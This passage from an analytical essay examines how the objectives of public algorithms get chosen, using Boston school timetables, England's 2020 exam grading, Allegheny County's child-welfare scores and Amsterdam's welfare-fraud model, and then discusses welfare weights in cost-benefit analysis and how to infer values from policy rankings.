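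The plan did well by the measures it was designed to improve. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Estimates of the yearly saving range from $12 million to $18 million. But WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times. The median change was one hour, and some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30.

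Whether the plan was fair to Black and Latino families depends on the measure. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular slot. Under the old timetable, the highest share in that slot was 39%, among white students. WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) gives Superintendent Tommy Chang's figures for elementary schools. Under the old timetable, 10% of white, 31% of Black and 27% of Latino students started before 8 a.m. The plan would have closed that gap by raising the share to just under half in each group, so many more young Black and Latino children would also have started early.

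That was the main objection of the Boston NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two allied groups, whose letter appears in *Read the letter from the NAACP condemning the new Boston Public School start times* (2017). They welcomed later high school starts, but argued that parents of colour more often work in low-wage jobs with fixed hours and can't easily look after their children when school ends at 1:15, or pay someone else to. The district's survey could have tested this, but too few people at some schools answered it. Bertsimas and colleagues concede that it was unclear whether families on different incomes wanted different times for their younger children.

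The four main aims did not include limiting disruption, although the program could handle it. The paper lists "limiting change" among the objectives the team explored with the district. Suppose moving a school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 gains 10 points on the other aims, and moving it to 8:30 gains 6. With no penalty for change, the program would choose 7:15. With a penalty above 3.2 points per hour of change, it would choose 8:30. Leaving the penalty out has the same effect as setting it to zero, and a parent reading the list of aims would have no reason to notice.

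The consultation hadn't revealed this either. It included 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but Goodman notes that it dealt with general aims and gave families no chance to try the model. People could agree that teenagers need sleep without knowing that acting on this would mean a 7:15 start for a six-year-old. When the new times came out, more than 8,000 people signed a petition, and some protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms".

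Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December 2017. His letter, reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, says the changes caused more disruption to family schedules "than we intended". The designers defended the tool by saying it lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of giving in to special interest groups. They also said the protesters' concerns could become new objectives in the formula. The second point is convincing, but it weakens the first, because a community that still has to add a major objective hasn't yet agreed on the standard.

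Explanations of the failure differ. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* attributes it to the size of the changes, while *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) says that stakeholders felt excluded. Two of the MIT designers later worked with San Francisco, where officials could explore thousands of near-optimal timetables themselves. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the city changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves over $5 million a year. The San Francisco case doesn't settle which explanation is right, because INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that officials could also see how much each timetable would disrupt existing routines.

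### England's exam grades

In England, a minister set the most important part of the objective in writing before anyone had built a model. The government had cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic. On 31 March, Williamson (2020), in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". He also asked for appeals to cover whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly.

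Two weeks later, Ofqual (2020) opened a consultation on the principles for standardising grades. More than 12,500 people and organisations responded to its first policy consultation, but the minister had already decided how generous the national results could be.

Teachers gave each student a grade and a place in a rank order. Ofqual's model then predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. The rank order determined who got which grade. If a school had produced no A* grades in the years the model used, and this year's students had done no better in earlier exams than previous students, even an outstanding student would probably not get one.

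Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that Ofqual tested several models and chose the one that predicted past grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups with protected characteristics, such as race or disability. Deciding how to measure accuracy was also a value choice. The report's headline measure, the share of students whose predicted grade was within one grade of their real result, treats a grade too high the same as a grade too low, even though a grade too low is much worse for a student whose university place depends on getting a B.

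There was also an exception for small groups. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years as well as the current one, the model put more weight on teachers' grades. Ofqual made the exception because no model can predict results reliably for so few people. But teachers' grades were generous on the whole, so students in small classes tended to benefit, although nobody had decided that they deserved higher grades.

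Ofqual had a serious case for standardising teachers' grades. Using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams taken at 18, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Most teachers interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so unchanged grades would also have penalised students whose teachers had been cautious. Ofqual compared its method to the way exam boards check teachers' marking of coursework in a normal year.

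It also reported that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. The other 3.6%, roughly 26,000 of the 718,276 A-level entries, differed by two grades or more. The 96.4% includes the grades of most of the students who were angry, because the model lowered about 39% of A-level grades, usually by one.

The government reversed its decision on 17 August, four days after the A-level results. Students received their teachers' grades, or the calculated grades if those were higher, as set out in Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020). The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had done much of what his education secretary had asked for. Under the model, the share of A-level grades at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points. After the change, the rise was 13 points, according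 to *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020).

The regulator, Ofqual, then changed its objective and said so more plainly than auditors usually see. It told the minister that for 2021 it would put public confidence above its better-known duty to secure standards, a step it called unprecedented. Students would not need to know as much as in 2019 to get the same grade.

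### Allegheny County's child-welfare scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives families reported to the county's child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20. A call screener decides whether to investigate, using the score as advice. The county's human services department commissioned the tool, and a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it. The county began using it in 2016, after public meetings and an outside ethics review.

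The score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Removal is an awkward proxy for serious harm because the child-welfare system itself decides when to remove a child. If the system has been quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, the tool will learn to rate those families as riskier.

In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued in an audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, that the tool's design decisions are policy decisions. For example, a household gets the score of its highest-scoring child, and the predictors include records of jail and mental health treatment. A parent can't erase those records, so a family may keep scoring high long after its circumstances have improved. People who can afford private treatment have fewer records in county data. These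 criticisms would hold even if the code had no errors, because they concern who decided that such records should count against a family, and with what public input.

The county's main defence is that the score only informs the screener and plays no part in the decision to remove a child. Some evidence suggests that screeners use their own judgement. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions and found that, compared with the algorithm alone, workers had cut the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20% to 9%. This supports the county's claim about human control, but it is an odd defence of the score, because the score alone would have produced the wider gap. The county kept using the tool after the audit.

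### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a tool that would pick out welfare applications for investigation more accurately and more fairly than its caseworkers did. A scandal over automated accusations of welfare fraud had brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021, and the city tried harder than most governments to avoid another. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025.

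The city's own staff developed Smart Check, with advice from outside consultants. They chose a model whose workings people could inspect, trained it on data from past investigations, limited it to 15 characteristics and left out nationality. Tests still showed that the first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often, so the team reweighted the data to reduce the gap.

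How far to reweight is also a value choice. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that how strong a fairness correction to apply is inevitably a question of values. Amsterdam's correction did not hold up when the city tried the tool on real applications in 2023. The bias reversed, and the tool wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city ended the pilot.

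The city had consulted its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, and the council objected to the whole project. Its members questioned why the city was putting so much effort into catching applicants' mistakes. Their complaint was about the model's objective, which was to find applications worth investigating. The team could adjust the model's fairness between groups by reweighting, but that could not give it a different objective, such as finding people who were missing out on benefits.

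### Who chose what

| | Boston | England | Allegheny | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | School district | Education minister, through Ofqual | County human services department | City government |
| Who set the broad goal | District, with the School Committee's approval | Minister | County officials | City officials |
| Who set the numbers | District staff set the weights, MIT wrote the formula | Ofqual, with expert advice | Researchers and county staff | City staff, with consultants' advice |
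| Consultation | About 10,000 people, mostly on general aims | Over 12,500 responses, after the minister's direction | Public meetings and an ethics review | Participation Council, which objected |
| What came in by default | No weight on disruption in the main aims | Advantage for small classes | Old records count against families | Past investigations decide what looks suspicious |
| Outcome | District withdrew the plan | Government reverted to teachers' grades | County kept the tool | City ended the pilot |

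Ministers and boards mostly approved goals few people would oppose, such as keeping grades stable or letting teenagers sleep. Williamson's direction was unusual in how tightly it limited the results. Staff then made choices that look minor, such as the two-to-one ratio between parents and staff in Boston. The researchers decided how to rescale answers and what the formula could express. They could truthfully say that the client had set the priorities, while the client could attribute the outcome to the algorithm.

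The defaults in the table are harder to attribute to anyone. Some were probably deliberate, since Ofqual explained its small-class rule and the MIT team knew that it could penalise change. But the people who approved the goals don't seem to have discussed these effects as choices about who should gain or lose. A list of what the objective leaves out may therefore be more useful to an auditor than the list of weights.

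These four cases became famous because something went wrong or because critics investigated. They can't show how often public algorithms lead to disputes, or whether the same division of labour works well elsewhere.

### Ranks, weights and budgets

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) offers a way to test the pattern because it studies the effects of a rule's structure even when every prediction is correct. It compares two simple structures. A hierarchical rule serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and everyone in the category where the money runs out has an equal chance of being served. A weighted rule gives each category a fixed share of the budget.

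Suppose a city has 100 homes for three categories of 60, 80 and 200 people. Under the hierarchical rule, their chances of getting a home are 100%, 50% and 0. If the homes are instead split 50%, 30% and 20% among the categories, the chances are 83%, 38% and 10%. With only 50 homes, the hierarchical chances become 83%, 0 and 0. The weighted chances all halve, so someone in the first category is still about 2.2 times as likely to get a home as someone in the second. Under the hierarchical rule, people in the first category go from being twice as likely as those in the second to being the only ones with any chance, even though the ranking is the same.

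One example uses shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees are more likely than other homeless people to be in families. A hierarchical rule houses families before single adults. If there is housing for only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get it under this rule. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, while a non-refugee would see refugees getting a 26% better chance. A weighted rule that gives families 70% of the housing cuts that advantage to 13%.

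The example resembles the four cases in one respect. Its rule never mentions refugees, so they gain an advantage by default, much as small classes did in England. Moon and Guha call such disparities direct consequences of intentional policy choices about whom to prioritise. The choice to put families first is intentional, but its effect on refugees could easily surprise the people who made it.

The paper also shows who set the budget, which the comparison of objectives misses. Within each school, England's model worked much like a hierarchical rule, allocating scarce top grades by the teachers' ranking. The minister made top grades scarce by asking for the usual distribution of grades, and the government later eased the scarcity by allowing more high ones, but a city with too few homes can't ease its shortage by changing its formula.

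The test's model is deliberately simple, and the researchers picked the 70% share arbitrarily. They also generally treat "policymakers" as a single actor who sets categories, ranks and weights, so although their results support the claim that these choices matter, they can't show who makes them in practice.

### Were the older rules any better?

The arrangements that preceded these algorithms also gave some interests more weight than others. Boston's previous timetable started three quarters of its high school students before 8 a.m. and gave young white children the fewest early starts. It lasted for decades, and there was no formula for anyone to protest against. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) suggests that the algorithm "made the choices stark", and that before it few parents had thought about the link between high school start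 times and teenagers' sleep. The old inequality remained after the district withdrew the algorithm's plan.

Narayanan also notes that bias is fairly easy to measure in a centralised automated system, and much harder to measure in a traditional one where many people make decisions and leave few usable records. Algorithms may therefore look worse than human discretion partly because researchers can examine them. Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own ways of deciding whom to investigate, and no one could rerun those decisions with one characteristic changed.

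The argument is strong, but it depends on people seeing the choices. Narayanan also warns that recasting questions of redistribution in technical terms can hide them from the public. Boston's families saw the new school start times before they saw any trade-off between sleep, cost and disruption. Goodman thinks they might have chosen more stability and less equity if they could have worked with a draft of the model. She adds that too many families may have found the plan unacceptable, however well the district explained it.

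Evidence from Allegheny County suggests that human discretion can also be better than the rule, because screeners there reduced a racial gap that the score alone would have produced. The screeners also gave some factors more weight than others, and Cheng and colleagues could measure their effect on the gap only because there was a score to compare their decisions with.

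## Can welfare weights be derived, or must someone choose them?

Officials in Boston or Amsterdam would have had an easier time if they could have shown that their weights followed from theory or evidence. Welfare economists have tried for decades to supply such weights, mostly for cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency converts a policy's effects into money and adds them up. They have narrowed the range of defensible weights, but every method of arriving at a single number relies on at least one judgement that the method can't justify.

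### Counting every pound the same

Standard cost-benefit analysis counts a pound the same whoever gets it. This implicitly gives more weight to richer people's welfare, because an extra £100 normally matters more to someone on £15,000 a year than to someone on £60,000. If it matters four times as much, counting the two sums equally gives the poorer person's welfare a quarter of the weight of the richer person's.

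Analysts also value many things by what people would pay for them. Suppose two households, one with an income of £15,000 a year and the other with £60,000, would each pay 0.5% of their income for the same improvement in air quality. An unweighted analysis would value that improvement at £75 a year for the poorer household and £300 for the richer one, four times as much.

The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* summarises an exchange about whether cost-benefit analysis is objective. Brian Mannix, of George Washington University, calls it a "normative science", a largely objective way to identify the public's values on a policy decision. Adam Finkel, of the University of Pennsylvania Law School, replies that it covertly depends on values that analysts bring to it, and he discusses 65 decisions where this happens. For each, he explains where the usual judgement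 came from, how analysts rationalise or hide it, and what they could have decided instead.

Finkel has a better case than Mannix on weights. Mannix's view has some merit, because what people would pay is a fact about them and not about the analyst, and two analysts who follow the same manual should get similar answers. But someone had to decide that the manual would have them add up pounds rather than welfare, and their agreement doesn't show that this decision was right. Finkel's list could also save an auditor some work, since it pairs each usual decision with an alternative to try.

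### The formula

The case for distributional weights (welfare weights that depend on income) starts from the falling value of extra income. Economists usually assume that the value of one more pound to someone with income y is proportional to 1 divided by y to the power η. Dividing this by the value of a pound to someone on the median income gives the weight:

Weight = (median income / own income)^η

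The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. At η = 0 everyone's pound counts the same.

| Own income | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 4 | 6.06 | 6.96 | 16 |
| Half the median | 2 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 4 |
| Twice the median | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

According to Equitable Growth (2025), an American think tank, the aim of weighting is for a dollar's worth of impact to represent the same amount of welfare whatever the person's income. In the clean-air example, η = 1 makes the two households' benefits equal, because as income rises, the amount a household would pay rises at the same rate as the value of a pound to it falls. At η = 1.3, the poorer household's clean air counts about one and a half times as much as the richer one's.

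Most agencies know the incomes of groups, not individuals, so they have to pick a figure to represent each group. HM Treasury's formula uses the group's median income. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom that HM Treasury commissioned, compares this method with averaging individuals' weights, using a simulated income distribution similar to Britain's. With medians, the poorest fifth of people count 2.7 times as much as the middle fifth. Averaging individuals' weights raises this to 3.2 times, because some people in the poorest fifth have incomes far below its median. Which method is better depends on who in the group gets the benefit.

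It can be difficult to find out who ends up with the benefits of a transport scheme. A new railway station may raise rents nearby, so that part of the benefit meant for poor tenants goes to their landlords. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* includes research on this question.

### Estimating η

Researchers have estimated η from several kinds of behaviour. One method uses income tax schedules, and assumes that the government set the rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of welfare. Under that assumption:

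η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

The marginal rate is the tax on the next pound earned, and the average rate is total tax divided by income. A marginal rate of 40% and an average rate of 30% imply an η of 1.43. If the average rate were 25%, η would be 1.78. A bigger gap means that tax rises more steeply with income, which would be an equal sacrifice only if the value of an extra pound falls quickly as income rises.

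Freeman and Groom collected the main British estimates along with surveys of experts. The last column below applies the formula to each.

| Evidence | η | Weight at half the median income |
|---|---|---|
| Current UK income tax rates | 1.52 | 2.86 |
| How households shift spending between years | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| How much insurance people buy | 2.19 | 4.56 |
| Reported life satisfaction at different incomes | 1.32 | 2.50 |
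| Pooled estimate from several methods | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Respondents to the review's own survey (median) | 1 | 2.00 |
| Experts among those respondents (median) | 1.4 | 2.64 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Insurance purchases show how much people dislike risk to their own money, which may not match how much they dislike inequality between other people. The purchases also depend on how well people understand the contracts. Tax schedules come from a public decision about who should pay, but governments also set rates to raise revenue, limit avoidance and win elections. The life-satisfaction method assumes that a 7 out of 10 means the same to everyone.

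Studies of domestic taxes commonly estimate η at between 1 and 2, while studies of foreign aid can produce estimates below 1. Governments apparently act as if inequality matters less when the poorer people live abroad.

The British figures are statistically compatible with a single value of about 1.5, and the pooled analysis rejects 1, but Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25. They gave less weight to evidence about private risk-taking and more to public choices and expert opinion, and they describe the result as a "deliberate social calibration". That approach is sensible, but a reviewer who trusted the pooled estimate more could have recommended 1.5 based on the same chapter.

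The difference can be large enough to change a rule. Take the earlier rules B and C, which give the poorer and richer groups 5 and 4 units or 4 and 7 units. B wins if the poorer group's weight is above 3. If the richer group has 2.5 times the poorer group's income, η = 1 gives a weight of 2.5 and C wins. At η = 1.25 the weight is 3.14 and B wins. The switching value of η is 1.2, between the median answer in the survey and the number that the review recommended. (The AI Economist's simulated workers had an η of 0.23, far below any of these estimates.)

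In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that there is no objective way to compare well-being between people and that every method of estimating the value of extra income needs strong assumptions, which suggests that weights "must be chosen judgmentally". He adds that an older person would probably get a smaller weight than a younger person with the same income, partly because older people have a shorter remaining life expectancy. Few governments would want to publish that weight, but an agency that uses the theory for income and ignores it for age is choosing which of its results to accept.

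### Britain and the United States

British guidance has long encouraged weights, and the 2003 edition of the Green Book told analysts to justify leaving them out. Few analysts followed this guidance. Between 2016 and 2020, only a handful of British cost-benefit analyses used weights, mainly for policies that moved income between rich and poor.

HM Treasury's February 2026 text says analysts "may" use weights, with an exponent of 1.3. It asks for clear analysis of the effects on each group's welfare when redistribution is an objective or the effects are highly significant, but only a description when the effects are small. It also tells decision makers to balance several considerations instead of picking the option with the best ratio of benefits to costs. A minister can therefore see the weighted result and choose a different option.

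HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, published the same month, used a different exponent. Its η is 1.0, although it similarly reduces the value of a pound to people who are better off, in this case people in a richer future. An extra pound for someone with twice the reference income was thus worth 50p if that person lived in the future and 41p if they were alive today. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because one can hold different views about inequality within a generation and between generations. Freeman and Groom wanted 1.25 for both, mainly to keep appraisals simple, and called this "a simplifying public convention" rather than an empirical finding. They also wanted weighted results to be standard whenever a policy affects groups very differently.

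HM Treasury was free to reject their advice. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury published a 19-page response on 28 October 2026. That day's update note on the web page for HM Treasury's *The Green Book* mentions changes to discounting but not to welfare weights.

American practice changed faster, but the change was later reversed. Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) guidance to federal agencies on regulatory analysis. The 2003 version had agencies report distributional effects separately from the main totals. A November 2023 revision added the option of weights based on the falling value of an extra dollar as income rises, according to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025). OMB's central value for η was 1.4.

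Equitable Growth (2023) had supported the change with an example from 2019, when the Trump administration proposed restricting eligibility for food aid. The official analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, which cancels out in an unweighted total. Suppose $1 billion moves from households on half the median income to taxpayers on twice the median. With η = 1.4, the loss counts as $2.64 billion and the gain as $0.38 billion, so the proposal has a net cost of $2.26 billion, not counting its other effects.

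Several economists objected. Viscusi, one of OMB's peer reviewers, recommended dropping the weights. Kenkel wrote that the draft no longer described the widely accepted principles of cost-benefit analysis, which deal with efficiency. Other critics were happy for agencies to publish more about who gains and loses, but thought that weights would hide a political decision inside a scientific-looking number. This last objection is reasonable when an agency publishes only the weighted total, but it is much weaker under the British rule that the weighted and unweighted totals must appear together.

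The new circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February, as Dudley (2025) recounts in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*. The 2003 version came back into force.

No new evidence about η caused the reversal. If the list in the example above also included rule A (2 units for the poorer group and 10 for the richer), a tool that followed the American guidance would have picked A in 2023, could have picked B in 2024, and would have gone back to A in 2025.

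### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists who care about inequality still think agencies should not use welfare weights. They think governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits, and choose other rules for efficiency alone. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser set out the argument in 1979.

For example, a government that wants the poorer group to get 5 units could choose rule B, which gives the richer group 4, or choose rule A and tax the richer group to provide the missing 3 units. If none of the tax money is lost, the poorer group ends up with 5 units and the richer group with 7, which is 3 more than it gets under B. Even if a third of the tax money is lost to administration and reduced work, the richer group pays 4.5 and keeps 5.5. B is the better way to get the poorer group to 5 units only if more than half of the money is lost.

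A rule that gives larger benefits to people on low incomes discourages work just as a tax does, because anyone who earns more loses part of those benefits. Using such a rule instead of a tax therefore doesn't avoid discouraging work, and it adds the rule's own inefficiency.

Arnold Harberger warned in 1978 that distributional weights could justify very wasteful projects. At η = 2, a pound given to someone with a quarter of another person's income counts 16 times as much, so a project could take £15 from the richer person, deliver £1 to the poorer one and still pass a weighted cost-benefit test. Supporters of a high η should say how much waste they would accept. Freeman and Groom calculate that when one person has twice as much as another, the acceptable loss on a transfer from the richer to the poorer is 50% at η = 1, 58% at η = 1.25 and 75% at η = 2.

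The law professor David Weisbach adds that an environmental agency knows a lot about pollution but little about a household's total income or the other rules that affect it. If every agency corrected for inequality on its own, he argues, some groups might get several corrections and others none. A tax authority can see most of a household's income and adjust a single tax schedule.

These are good arguments, but they depend on the tax change happening. A regulator usually can't attach a tax change to a new rule, and the legislature may not pass one. If A goes ahead alone, the poorer group gets 2 units instead of 5. If the same towns lose each time, gains and losses won't even out over many efficient decisions, as defenders sometimes say they will. Freeman and Groom note that two recent government reviews argued for a larger role for weights, partly because existing policies have done little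 to reduce regional inequality.

Money also can't replace everything that these tools allocate. A tax credit doesn't compensate a patient who dies waiting for a kidney, and it couldn't have restored the university place that a student lost because of Ofqual's model. A school timetable may harm one family much more than another with the same income, but an income tax treats them alike.

Finally, the argument does not support unweighted objectives in tools that design taxes. Hylland and Zeckhauser wanted governments to address inequality through the tax schedule, so whoever sets that schedule still needs weights. Their case for leaving weights out is strongest for rules such as pollution standards, when the losses are financial and the rule comes with an actual transfer.

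### Weights for more than income

An income formula can't express many common views about who deserves help. Suppose two people each have £30,000 after tax. One earned £40,000 and paid £10,000 in tax, and the other earned £30,000 and paid none. A formula based on spending power gives them the same weight, though many people would rather give a tax cut to the first.

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a way to include such views in 2016. Their "generalised social marginal welfare weights" don't have to come from a utility function. The designer sets a weight g for each person directly, and a small reform counts as an improvement if

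g₁ × gain₁ + g₂ × gain₂ + … + gₙ × gainₙ > 0

Each gain is measured in money and is negative for people who lose. The weight can depend on how much tax someone pays, whether their income came from luck or effort, or whether they would have a job if benefits were lower. A designer who gives zero weight to people who would have a job if benefits were lower is expressing the distinction between the "deserving" and "undeserving" poor as a number. Kasy found the same distinction implicit in economists' praise for the Earned Income Tax Credit.

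The approach makes such judgements visible, which is useful for an audit, but it doesn't derive them. It also has a problem when used in software that searches through many options. The weights apply to small changes from the present situation, and they change as the situation changes. Itai Sher has shown that they can lead to inconsistent comparisons of tax policies, so a program could make a series of apparent improvements and end up where it started.

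Freeman and Groom found a milder version of this problem in the Green Book's use of two exponents. The weights work for a small project, but if projects can also change average consumption, the weights may not be consistent with any single social welfare function unless the exponents are equal.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler takes a different route, called prioritarianism. He keeps a measure of each person's well-being and gives extra priority to people whose well-being is low. A common version is:

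W = [u₁^(1 − γ) + u₂^(1 − γ) + … + uₙ^(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Here u is well-being and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. The formula is the ordinary utilitarian sum at γ = 0 and uses the logarithm of u at γ = 1. The exponent η describes how much well-being a pound produces, while γ describes how much a unit of well-being counts.

Suppose η = 1, so that well-being is the natural logarithm of the ratio of income to subsistence income, and that the median income is 16 times subsistence. Well-being is then 2.77 at the median and 2.08 at half the median. A utilitarian gives a pound to someone at half the median a weight of 2, relative to a pound to someone at the median. Setting γ = 1 multiplies that weight by 2.77/2.08, raising it to 2.67.

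The designer has to choose both γ and the subsistence income, where well-being starts. If subsistence were a quarter of the median, the weight would rise from 2.67 to 4, even though neither person's income had changed. The utilitarian weight would still be 2.

Freeman and Groom mention Adler's approach but use a framework without this extra step. Adding γ to Freeman and Groom's exponent, η, could count concern for the worse off twice, because some of the evidence for η comes from tax schedules and surveys about inequality. Those may already reflect that concern as well as the falling value of extra money as people get richer. The life-satisfaction estimate of 1.32 would be a safer starting point for a prioritarian.

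### Arrow and Harsanyi

Two famous theorems come up in arguments about whether a society can have a single objective. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers methods that use only people's rankings of the options. With three or more options, no such method can meet all of these conditions: it always produces a consistent social ranking, follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, and doesn't let one person dictate the result.

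Collective objectives are not necessarily arbitrary, though people sometimes conclude that they must be. A social welfare function takes account of how much each person gains or loses, as well as how each person ranks the options. Amartya Sen and others showed that Arrow's conditions become compatible once one can compare gains between people. A tool that maximises a weighted sum can therefore rank every option without contradiction, but it depends on the kind of comparison that Hammitt thinks nobody can make objectively.

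Some methods discard those comparisons and run into problems again. Boston, for example, rescaled each respondent's scores in its start-time survey to run from 0 to 1, which lets an option nobody wants change the winner. Suppose two parents score 8:00 as 7 and 9:00 as 5, and a third scores them 1 and 7. With only these two times, 8:00 wins with a rescaled total of 2 against 1. If a 6:00 start is added and all three parents score it as 1, the first two parents' rescaled scores for 9:00 each rise from 0 to 0.67, and 9:00 wins with 2.33 against 2.

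John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is more encouraging for anyone who wants to use a formula. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This supports the usual form of the social welfare function, but many different sets of weights satisfy the theorem.

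Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by asking what someone would choose if they had the same chance of being anyone in society. The answer depends on measuring everyone's utility on a common scale, which the theorem doesn't provide. A designer could double the numbers that represent one person's utility, halve that person's weight and get the same ranking of policies.

Some people reject Harsanyi's conditions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that they ignore the value of giving people a fair chance. If two identical patients need the same kidney, a weighted sum with equal weights gives tossing a coin the same score as handing the kidney to the first patient, though most people would see a difference.

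Prioritarians have to give up one of the conditions as well. Suppose two people can each have 4.5 units of well-being for certain, or toss a coin that leaves one of them with 9 and the other with 1. Both prefer the toss, because it gives each an average of 5. A tool that adds up the square roots of well-being gives the certain option 4.24 and the toss 4, so it picks the option that neither person wants. A designer can defend this by arguing that the toss is sure to leave someone badly off, but that is a moral argument, and the two people might not accept it.

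## Can an outsider recover the values from a rule?

Even if theory can't supply the weights, an auditor can work backwards from a finished rule to the weights it implies, as researchers did with one state's pandemic restrictions. Someone with the code or the stated objective can also run other tests, but most people affected by a rule have neither.

Values are hard to recover from a priority list because there are two possible reasons for a high place on it. Officials who put poor households first for a cash transfer may think that poor people's welfare counts for more, or they may count everyone's welfare equally and choose those households because they gain more from the money. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for distinguishing these reasons and tried it on PROGRESA, the Mexican cash-transfer programme.

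### One ranking, three sets of weights

Suppose a programme ranks a poor household first, a middle-income household second and a better-off household third. It scores each household by multiplying its gain from the programme by its welfare weight. Each row of this table produces the same ranking:

| Gains (poor, middle, better-off) | Welfare weights | Weighted gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 12, 8, 4 |
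| 6, 4, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 6, 4, 2 |
| 12, 6, 2 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 12, 9, 4 |

In the last row, the better-off household has the highest weight but still ranks last. Two people who don't know how much each household gains could argue at length about whether this ranking favours the poor.

Measuring the gains narrows the possible weights but doesn't determine them. If the poor, middle and better-off households gain 12, 6 and 2, the ranking shows only that the poor household's weight is more than half the middle one's, and that the middle one's is more than a third of the better-off one's. Equal weights would also meet both conditions.

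The range narrows when households in the same income group gain different amounts. If the programme ranks a poor household that gains 5 above a middle-income household that gains 6, the weight on poor households must be more than 1.2 times the weight on middle-income ones. If it also ranks a poor household that gains 4 below that middle-income household, the weight on poor households must be less than 1.5 times the middle-income weight. A list of several thousand households contains many such comparisons.

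### How the value audit works

Björkegren and colleagues assume that the value of including a household has this form:

Value = w × (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + a)

Here w is the household's welfare weight, which can depend on characteristics such as income. Each d is the programme's effect on one outcome for that household, and each b is the weight on that outcome. The constant a is the value of giving the household the transfer regardless of its measured effects.

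The analyst first estimates how the programme's effect varies with household characteristics, preferably using a randomised trial. This means comparing households that got the programme with similar ones that didn't.

In the second step, a program looks for the weights by adjusting w and b until the actual ranking is as probable as possible. The model treats the ranking as a series of picks, first from the whole list and then from the households that are left. A household's chance of being the next pick is e^value divided by the sum of e^value for all the households still on the list. If three households have values of 2, 1.5 and 1, the chance of getting them in that order is about 32%. If their values were equal, the chance would be about 17%, the same as for any other order. Because the model allows for error, a few odd placements don't rule out an otherwise good set of weights.

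An analyst cannot recover the values from a rule if every characteristic that affects a household's gains may also affect its welfare weight, which is how much the household counts. The analyst could then explain any ranking with welfare weights alone, by assuming that each kind of household counts as much as its rank suggests. So the analyst has to name some characteristics and assume that they affect how much a household gains but not how much it counts. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

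For PROGRESA, the researchers assumed that officials didn't care about the mix of ages and sexes in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or of men aged 55 and over. That assumption seems reasonable for the number of younger women but a little less so for the number of older men, because the government revised its ranking in 2003 to give older households more priority. The researchers did, however, let the weight vary with the age of the household head. An analyst who rejects the assumption can fix some of the values in advance, for example by giving all households equal weight, and solve for the others.

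### What the PROGRESA ranking implied

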